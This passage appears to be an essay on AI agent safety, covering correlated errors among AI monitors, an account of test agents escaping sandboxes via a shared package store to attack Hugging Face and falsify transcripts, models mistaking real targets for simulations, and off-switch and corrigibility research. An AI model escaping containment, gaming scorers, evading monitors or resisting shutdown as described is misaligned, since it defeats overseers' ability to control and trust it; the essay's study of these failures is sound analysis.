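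The company could create a safe state by having the agent copy all the records and delete nothing until a person has checked the copies. Anyone could then stop the agent at any moment and the old database would still be complete. This requires twice the storage, and staff must keep two databases in sync for a time. Some actions can't be made reversible. Nobody can unsend an email or make a stranger forget a password, and money sent to a fraudster is rarely recovered.

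Another remedy is to widen the agent's permissions in stages. It might begin by only reading the records, then move 100 of them, then 10,000 and then the rest, with a person checking the results each time. A mistake in the first batch would affect at most 100 customers. But if each check takes a day, an afternoon's work takes most of a week. Good behaviour with the first 100 records is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle the rest if the later records are different, or if the agent can tell that somebody is checking the early ones.

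A limit on spending or access restricts the damage an agent can do without anyone having to judge its plans. An agent with a $500 daily limit can waste at most $500 a day. But the limit must cover all agents together, because 700 agents with that allowance could spend $350,000 a day. The limit will also sometimes block a sensible purchase, which will tempt the company to allow exceptions.

An AI agent therefore often has a safe state, but that state depends on the task, and somebody has to design it before the agent starts work. This is a problem for general-purpose agents, because the developer does not know what tasks its customers will set.

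### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

People can't review everything that thousands of AI agents do, so developers use other AI models to monitor them. A monitor adds little protection if it overlooks the same things as the agent or the other monitors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same answer 60% of the time, against the third expected by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Shared mistakes may therefore become a larger part of the problem as models improve.

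Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. A safety monitor with this fault would approve dangerous actions that it mistook for safe ones.

Copies of one model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had groups of ten copies forecast the answers to 50 questions. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then *N* of them are worth about

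*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. The average correlation between copies was 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 forecasters. Ten copies working together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one working alone, at 70.2%.

Buying models from different companies may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they seem, because two perfect forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will also have identical errors. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of companies supplying a system's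 models is a poor guide to its independence, and that designers should measure how the models fail.

These figures come from exam questions, and spotting a dangerous action is a different task, so they can't be applied directly to safety monitors. But shared mistakes would weaken a pair of monitors much as a shared power supply weakens other barriers. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, 1% of those actions get past both. If the second monitor instead misses 60% of the actions that the first one misses, 6% get past both. Adding a different kind of barrier, such as unplugging a network cable, would probably help more than adding another model, because it would not share a language model's blind spots.

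### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The attacker in the Hugging Face case was a large group of agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

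The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages, which OpenAI provided because many tasks required the agents to install software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the store, then used it to reach the internet | One team noticed some of this around 26 May |
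| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Received an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the takeover, rebuilt the store and repaired the flaws it knew about |
| 7–9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Had restarted its security tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Found other people's login details online and took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems | Did not notice |
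| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert, traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents and stopped the test |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

One cause was the test itself, because no model has solved 198 of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board. Another cause was training, in which OpenAI had sometimes rewarded the research model for reaching the right result in a way nobody intended. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often as training went on.

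OpenAI says that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, but METR says they did so mainly to learn how to deceive an automatic scorer. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents were acting on what Leveson would call a wrong model of the test, and could have passed just by submitting the flags.

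The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, so they were not confused about whether they had permission. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

### Which assumption failed?

The assumption of independence failed most clearly. The agents had separate sandboxes, but all the sandboxes were connected to one store, which served as a meeting place, a way out and a place to leave things for later. The agents' attempts to escape were not independent either. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has one chance in 1,000 of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

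1 − (999/1,000)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and if that agent posts its discovery on a message board, all 1,200 can use it. A barrier that would almost certainly hold against one agent would probably not hold against the group.

OpenAI's monitors raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack, so detection worked better than the outcome suggests. But the managers responsible for responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI detected nothing during the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe.

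The agents also inserted false outputs into more than 7% of the transcripts, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. All the insertions the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. But a monitor that relies on an agent's record of its actions can't detect much if the agent learns to falsify that record.

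A safe state existed in June. No customer depended on the test, so OpenAI could have ended it with little disruption, much as a driver stops a train. By 19 July, stopping the agents was no longer enough. That day, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. OpenAI had to stop the test, remove 22 administrator accounts and rebuild several systems.

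STPA's questions about commands fit these events closely. For the command "stop the test", they give:

| How a command can be unsafe | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June |
| It ends too soon | OpenAI paused some tests after 5 July and restarted them on 7 July |
| It comes too late | OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended |
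| It does harm in itself | This did not happen here, but it could with an agent that was halfway through moving records |

Such a table is easy to fill in afterwards. An analyst in April would probably have drawn each agent in its own sandbox, with no lines connecting the agents, and so would have missed the message board. But the analyst could still have asked who would stop the test after an alert, and how quickly.

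The investigation was also not fully independent. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

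### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its security tests. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests had left the connection open.

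The three models involved behaved differently. The oldest recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Another planned to publish a malicious software package and noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. A model that recognises a test may hide a fault, but it is also dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test, because it may then do things that only a test would permit.

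Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right about how the models reached the internet, since they did not have to get past any barrier and checking the connection would have revealed the problem. It is less convincing about the oldest model, which continued after recognising the mistake.

### Bad containment or a new kind of hazard?

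Defenders of the artefact view can explain the OpenAI attack as ordinary bad engineering. OpenAI set impossible tasks, rewarded shortcuts in training, connected thousands of sandboxes to one store, and restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the store. The familiar remedies are to separate the networks, give each agent as little access as possible, and stop the test automatically when an alarm sounds. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

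Critics can point to what happened after OpenAI repaired the store. On 6 July, OpenAI put a rebuilt version into use without the flaws it had found, and within two days the agents had reached the internet again by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Nobody told them to do this or to organise themselves into teams. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation.

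Both accounts fit the known facts, but further experiments could help decide between them. Researchers could repeat the test inside much stronger containment, with an automatic stop. The defenders' account would gain support if the same model could not get out, and the critics' would if it kept finding new ways out of systems that independent experts had judged secure. In simpler, preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they worked with the instructions and software it gives customers. This is encouraging, but a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would leave seven, and one agent can discover a method that all the others then use.

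Researchers could also remove the suspected causes one at a time. If agents stopped probing their sandboxes when given solvable tasks, the test would be mainly at fault, whereas continued probing would make training the more likely cause. METR could not run such experiments on the main model because OpenAI had locked it away. LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained about this and about OpenAI's power to set the inquiry's scope and redact the report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to record all such incidents and to investigate the motives behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives.

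The escape of 20 September showed that an agent could still get out two months after the July attack. It does not settle the question, because the automatic stop was apparently still missing, so the escape did not test good containment. For now, the defenders have the better explanation of why the July attack succeeded, because OpenAI had several opportunities to prevent it by ordinary means. But the critics are right that the containment faced an unusual challenge from hundreds of agents looking for a new way through and telling one another what they found.

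## Can a system that pursues goals be relied on to accept being switched off?

Fail-safe design also assumes that a system does not interfere with its own safeguards. A boiler has no reason to interfere with its safety valve, but an AI agent can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

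### Why might a system resist?

The argument needs five premises:

1. The system compares the actions open to it and takes the one it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It expects to achieve more of its goal if it keeps running than if people switch it off.
3. It knows that people may switch it off, and it can make this less likely, for instance by disabling the switch, deceiving the operator or copying itself to another computer.
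4. By the standard of its goal, doing so costs less than it gains.
5. Nothing else in its goal gives it a strong enough reason to leave the switch alone.

Suppose a system gets 100 points for finishing a task, there is a 10% chance that somebody stops it first, and the effort of disabling its off switch subtracts 3 points. It can expect 90 points if it leaves the switch alone and 97 if it disables it, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death.

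*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the same reasoning to repairs. If programmers give a system the wrong goal and later try to correct it, the system has a reason to stop them, even if it knows which goal they intended, because the correction would make its current goal less likely to be achieved.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the second and fifth premises. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) considers systems whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He points out that a system may have several goals, and one of them, such as respect for what people want, may outweigh its reason to keep running. Many goals would also be harder to achieve in a catastrophe, so a system with such a goal might do better by stopping. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also objects that we can learn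 little about how a particular agent will behave from facts about most possible value functions.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to fill this gap by assuming that training settles what a system values only in situations it encountered in training. On this assumption, every set of values that fits the training is equally likely in a new situation, and most of them favour staying switched on. Thorstad replies that learning carries over to new situations. For example, someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one before.

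Thorstad's criticisms succeed against the claim that nearly every capable system will resist being switched off. But an engineer who relies on an off-switch needs a reason to think the system won't interfere with it, and gaps in the argument that it will resist don't provide one.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to find a reason for a system that pursues goals to accept being switched off. In their game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

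Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Its options are worth:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Deferring** to a person who blocks only bad actions: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by deferring to the person because she has information it lacks. If she switches it off, the action it was about to take must have been bad, so stopping doesn't set back its goal.

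Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This is better than acting at once only if the error rate *e* is below 0.4. A fixed error rate is a simplification; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Their example of a person who should not have the switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

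If the robot instead has confidence *p* that the action is good, acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. For a robot that thinks the action is more likely good than bad, deferring is therefore better only if the person's error rate, *e*, is less than 1 − *p*, the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
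|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never |

A robot that is certain about what people want gains nothing by letting them switch it off, even if they never make mistakes. Its deference depends on being uncertain about what they want, so this protection is weakest when the robot is confident but wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

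Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The result also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her. If it could learn this in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Ryan Carey has shown that a robot with mistaken initial beliefs about people's values or rationality may still refuse correction. Better information doesn't reliably help either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when each side knows things the other doesn't, telling either side more can make the robot defer more or less.

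Soares and colleagues had already identified a more basic problem. The system's uncertainty has to cover the mistake that the programmers actually make, and they don't know in advance which mistake that will be. For example, programmers might tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The system is uncertain, as the game requires, so it may study whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it has no doubt that it should maximise inner satisfaction, so it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

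### Can designers make a system indifferent to the switch?

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It would let people change it or turn it off, would not deceive or manipulate them, and would repair a broken safety device or at least report it. They then set five requirements for a system with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
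2. It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. Any new systems it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its ordinary work as well as it can.

The third requirement rules out simply rewarding the system for shutting down. Suppose the system earns 10 points for doing its work. If shutting down earns 4, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 15, it has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by doing something alarming.

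The reward therefore has to match the value of the work exactly, even as that value changes. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives or the person, unless it were indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues examine a version of this idea. If *W* is the value of the system's work and *S* the value of shutting down properly, the system tries to maximise

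- *W*, if nobody presses the button
- *S* + *f*, if somebody does

where the compensation *f* is the expected value of *W* if nobody presses the button, minus the expected value of *S* if somebody does. If these are 10 and 4, the compensation is 6, and the system expects 10 points either way. Soares and colleagues prove that it will shut down when somebody presses the button, and that it will not sacrifice any of its work to make this more or less likely.

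The method still fails in two ways. One is that it doesn't meet the fourth requirement. Suppose the system is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when the button is pressed takes slightly more work. The system won't do that work, however dangerous the machines would be if they kept going, because the compensation makes up for any loss in *S*.

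It can also break the third. Suppose a coin is about to land, and the system gets 10 points for heads and none for tails. If the system only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the value of *W* without a press would be 10, and the compensation would raise the value with a press to 10 as well. The system therefore builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time. A more powerful system might commit itself to doing damage whenever its work went badly, so that people would switch it off.

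Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the compensation might solve the coin problem, but they find the machinery problem harder. They also admit that nobody has defined what shutting down means for a system in the middle of a construction project, where stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

They oppose penalising a system for resisting shutdown while leaving its reasons to resist in place, because it may find ways of resisting that the penalties don't cover. They say that nobody should fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Their approach is close to Hansson's inherently safe design, though engineers often add barriers as well, in case they are wrong.

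### Thornley's theorem and proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to establish exactly which systems would leave a shutdown button alone. His main theorem, published in 2024 and restated by Thorstad, applies to agents that have consistent preferences, plan ahead, and care about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. It can therefore be trusted to leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

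Thorstad objects that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would mind ignoring it. Thorstad adds that although his dog doesn't always do what he wants, it will not attack him.

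That is a fair reply to the theorem, but it works only if the agent cares about what people want, which developers still have to achieve. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised this was outside their task.

Thornley's own solution is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. He calls the condition "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Suppose an agent can write a report under these conditions:

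| | Better report | Worse report |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after 50,000 steps | 5 points | 3 points |
| Shutdown after 100,000 steps | 9 points | 7 points |

A POST agent never chooses a worse report over a better one of the same length, but it chooses at random between the early 5-point report and the late 9-point one. It has no preference between 5 points early and either 7 or 9 points late, so a larger reward for running longer does not give it a reason to avoid shutdown. This differs from ordinary indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between 5 early and 7 late, and preferred 9 late to 7 late, would have to prefer 9 late to 5 early.

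Thornley argues that POST, with some other conditions, makes an agent neutral, meaning that it won't sacrifice performance to change when it shuts down. Suppose an agent has a 65% chance of shutting down early and scoring 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late and scoring 9. It could spend time writing a program that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its scores would fall to 1 and 7. An agent that maximises its average score would write the program, because the average would rise from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent wouldn't, because it would score lower whether it shut down early or late.

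### Does the training work?

Developers can train for POST by having an agent repeat the same task without remembering its earlier choices, and reducing its reward when it keeps choosing the same length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, multiply the agent's score, as a fraction of the best score possible at that length, by

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen that length, *i* is the number of the current attempt, and *k* is the number of lengths available. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths on both its first attempts, a third long attempt earns 0.9 times its score, and a short one earns about 1.11 times. Because the agent can't remember what it chose before, it does best by choosing between the two lengths at random with equal probability.

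Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this on simple programs that collect coins in a small grid, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Cullen and colleagues extended it to more advanced learning programs and to language models, but later found that their language-model results were partly due to the order of the answers. They repeated the tests on four fairly small language models with the answers in random order, and reported the new results in an October 2026 update, *Towards shutdownable agents*.

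Neutrality is scored from 0, when a model always chooses the same length, to 1, when it chooses each of two lengths half the time. After the new training, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with less than 0.06 for conventionally trained models, and they still almost always chose the better piece of work. On questions like the one about the extra program, the share of answers that gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than with conventional training. Where the models had little to gain, it was 17 to 27 points lower.

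These results are promising, but the models were choosing between descriptions of imaginary jobs. The results don't show whether a much more capable agent would accept shutdown halfway through a real job.

Thorstad's main criticism is that the method makes agents less useful. A neutral agent in the coin game still chooses a short run half the time, even if a long run would earn it far more coins. He compares its reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay. The tax dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that it could make its run longer.

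Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness is not the number of coins collected. They expect a neutral agent in the wider world to behave roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person could still work well. Neutrality may be a small drawback in an agent that writes software, because people can decide how long to run it. It would be a larger one in an agent that monitors patients, if nobody else made sure that it kept running. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair a broken shutdown button, but a neutral agent has no reason of its own to do so, because the repair would take effort and change only when the agent shuts down.

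Other researchers have proposed different goals. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) recommends building systems whose final goal is to be shut down, so that one that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of doing harm. But such a system might manipulate people into switching it off, which is the worry behind Soares and colleagues' third requirement. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, has a system choose its actions as if it could refuse any change to its goals without giving anything up, so that it gains nothing by preventing one. He reports that this worked in small grid environments and with language models instructed to choose this way.

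### Do these arguments apply to language models?

The theorems are about agents with consistent preferences, and there are good reasons to doubt that present language models are such agents. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who questions whether goal maximisation is the right description of AI systems in general. The problem that Cullen and colleagues found supports this doubt, because an agent that simply maximised its score would not be influenced by which answer came first.

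The theorems do not show that today's models will resist being switched off. But the off-switch game is not evidence that they will accept it, because the game assumes a robot that consistently maximises what it believes a person wants. A model can obstruct a shutdown without having consistent preferences. Developers train AI agents to work around obstacles, and an agent may treat an instruction to stop as another obstacle even if it has no general wish to survive.

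But training could also teach a system to accept correction. *The Veto Variable* describes the researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that this could become a stable habit if developers reward deference and penalise avoiding shutdown.

In tests, current models usually stop when told to, but Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found none that complied in every situation. Thorstad thinks much of the apparent resistance is confusion about unclear instructions, and cites research in which clearer instructions removed it. Biyani and colleagues report that some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. These models gave their unfinished work as the reason, though a model's stated reason may not be the real cause. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, but if somebody needs a system to stop at once, it can do as much damage by carrying on out of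 confusion as by resisting deliberately.

### Is an off-switch still a design feature?

Whether an off-switch works regardless of the system's goals depends mostly on what the system can access. If an AI agent runs only on its developer's computers and can't affect their power supply, the developer can cut the power without the agent's cooperation. This is a conventional design feature, which engineers can test as they would test a brake. OpenAI could still stop its July test once its staff decided to.

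Whether an off switch works depends on the system's motives once the system can copy itself to other computers, change the software that would stop it, or mislead the people who decide when to use the switch. Soares and colleagues expected that highly capable systems might be very difficult to correct without the systems' cooperation. Developers can train systems to cooperate, but they can't yet reliably confirm that the training has worked.

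Developers should keep the switch out of the system's reach and treat trained acceptance of shutdown as an additional barrier whose failure rate nobody knows. They shouldn't assume that this barrier fails independently of the others, because a system that would resist shutdown might also try to get around its sandbox and monitors.

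## Does the professional ethics of engineers reach AI development?

Before a company tests a dangerous AI model, someone has to decide whether the sandbox and off switch are good enough, and someone has to stop the test if they are not. These people usually work for the company that wants the results. Engineers in other fields have long faced the same conflict, and their professional codes require them to put the public first.

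### What the codes demand

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If an employer insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, the engineer must refuse to sign them, notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

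The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (ACM, 2018) is meant for everyone who works in computing, and it mentions machine learning directly. It calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them often as people use it, "or it should not be deployed". Professionals should admit when they lack the expertise for a job, and their own ethical judgment should settle whether they do it. They must also report signs of danger and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, though the code also states that careless reporting can do harm.

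These rules give AI developers sensible guidance. The duty to report signs of danger would have applied to the OpenAI team that in May noticed some of what the agents in its hacking test were doing. NSPE's duty to notify the authorities would probably have helped less, because it begins when somebody overrules an engineer, and in June OpenAI's own on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

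### What gives a code force?

A code of ethics alone seems to change very little. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a study in which the ACM Code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. It also cites a review of research on many occupations, which found that codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

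Medicine has several ways to enforce its standards. Doctors need a licence, and a medical board can take it away. Patients can sue for malpractice, and ethics committees examine difficult cases. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to their patients, which means they must put the patient's interests ahead of their own.

Professional ethics in structural engineering get much of their force from a required signature. American authorities generally won't accept the plans for a large building unless a licensed engineer has signed and sealed them. If a property company wants thinner columns than its engineer thinks safe, she can refuse to sign. The company can dismiss her, but it then needs another licensed engineer, who would also risk losing a licence by signing. Engineers also have settled methods, so two who check the same column should get roughly the same answer, and a licensing board can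 tell whether one of them was incompetent.

A licence matters because refusal protects the public only if nearly everyone refuses. Suppose a dangerous project needs one engineer's approval, and the company can ask ten engineers in turn. If each has a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one approves is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If the fear of losing a licence raises each engineer's chance of refusing to 99%, the chance of approval falls to

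1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

Most software developers don't need a licence. The Association for Computing Machinery can expel members who break its code of ethics, but they can go on working in the same job. The American body that sets licensing examinations for engineers introduced one in software engineering in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it.

### Mittelstadt's four gaps in 2026

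By 2019, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that such principles work in medicine because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

Medicine has a common aim, backed by fiduciary duties. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, but the people who build an AI system, use it and live with its effects may want different things. Companies and their employees still generally owe their main duties to shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but usually only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

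Doctors and patients share an aim, which AI developers and their users may not. This gap is less serious than it looks, because structural engineers work without a shared aim too. Their client may want the cheapest building that will sell, while the public wants a safe one. The profession deals with this conflict by ranking public safety above the client's wishes, and AI developers could adopt the same ranking.

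Mittelstadt also thinks AI lacks a professional history. Over centuries, doctors have worked out what makes a good doctor and revised their standards after terrible failures. AI developers come from many fields, often never meet the people they harm, and may not fully understand the systems they help build. They have more shared experience now than in 2019, including the attack on Hugging Face. The leading companies also publish safety policies, but they set these norms themselves and can rewrite them.

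His third gap is the lack of proven methods for putting principles into practice. Almost everyone supports "fairness" and "dignity", but people disagree about what the words require, so developers interpret them as they see fit. This objection is weaker for safety, since people agree, for example, that AI agents shouldn't break into strangers' computers. The difficulty with safety is mainly technical. Developers now have tests for dangerous abilities and hazard analysis methods such as STPA, but no accepted methods for showing that an AI agent doing open-ended work is safe.

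Accountability has changed most. Victims have sued AI companies, the European Union has extended strict product liability to software, and California has passed laws on AI. Nearly all of this applies to companies, and no licensing board can bar an individual from training AI models. Mittelstadt himself warns against focusing on individuals, because their employers limit what they can do. He is right that managers set the deadlines and budgets. But a licensed engineer's signature gives her a power that her manager cannot take over, and rules for companies alone do not give AI developers a similar power.

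### Could courts treat AI developers as professionals?

In an ordinary negligence case, a defendant who followed custom can still lose. But courts usually judge doctors and lawyers by their profession's customary practice, and the jury is then not allowed to decide that the custom itself is too lax.

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, thinks people misunderstand this malpractice standard. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that it is neither a stricter standard nor a reward for prestige. It protects people whose work often turns out badly even when they do it well. When a patient dies, for instance, a jury can too easily find fault with the surgeon. Choi would apply the standard to an occupation that meets three conditions:

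1. The work depends on judgment, because the science is uncertain.
2. Some bad results are unavoidable, however competent the worker.
3. Society cannot do without the service.

In *Software as a Profession*, Choi (2020) argues that software developers should have professional status, which courts have refused them. He is less sure about AI developers. Programmers design conventional software line by line, but a model's structure comes mostly from its training data, and its developers make fewer choices. Some of those choices still rest on trial and error, and some harm is unavoidable. Choi's main doubt is whether AI is essential. He compares it to aviation in the 1930s, when American legal scholars classed flying as "ultrahazardous" and operators could face strict liability for crashes. He recommends treating AI the same way for now. He also wonders why courts should let AI developers govern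 themselves when many leaders of the field think self-governance cannot work.

The malpractice standard would look more attractive if AI becomes essential. It would give legal backing to people pressing for better practice inside the AI community, according to a review of Choi's article published on the legal website Jotwell. But the few leading AI companies would largely set the custom by which courts judged them.

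The standard also fits containment poorly. The uncertain choices Choi describes are mostly about how to train a model. Whether to connect thousands of sandboxes to one shared store is a computer security question. Experts agree on much more in that field, so they could help a jury apply ordinary reasonable care.

Sharma (2025) objects that Choi does not go far enough. She argues that a new standard of care is unlikely to reform AI development without self-governing professional institutions and a change of culture.

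### Must you refuse if a competitor will carry on?

Companies face the same difficulty as the ten engineers. Anthropic's published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

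The usual argument for such a rule is that a careful company gains nothing by stopping if a careless one continues, but this depends on how the danger arises. If two companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4%. If one company stops, the chance falls to 2%, unless stopping raises the competitor's risk. Stopping therefore helps even if the competitor continues, as long as it doesn't double the competitor's risk.

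Suppose instead that the danger comes only from whichever company first builds a certain system. The careful company would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it were first, the careless one would have a 3% chance, and each is equally likely to be first. The overall risk is 2%, but it rises to 3% if the careful company drops out.

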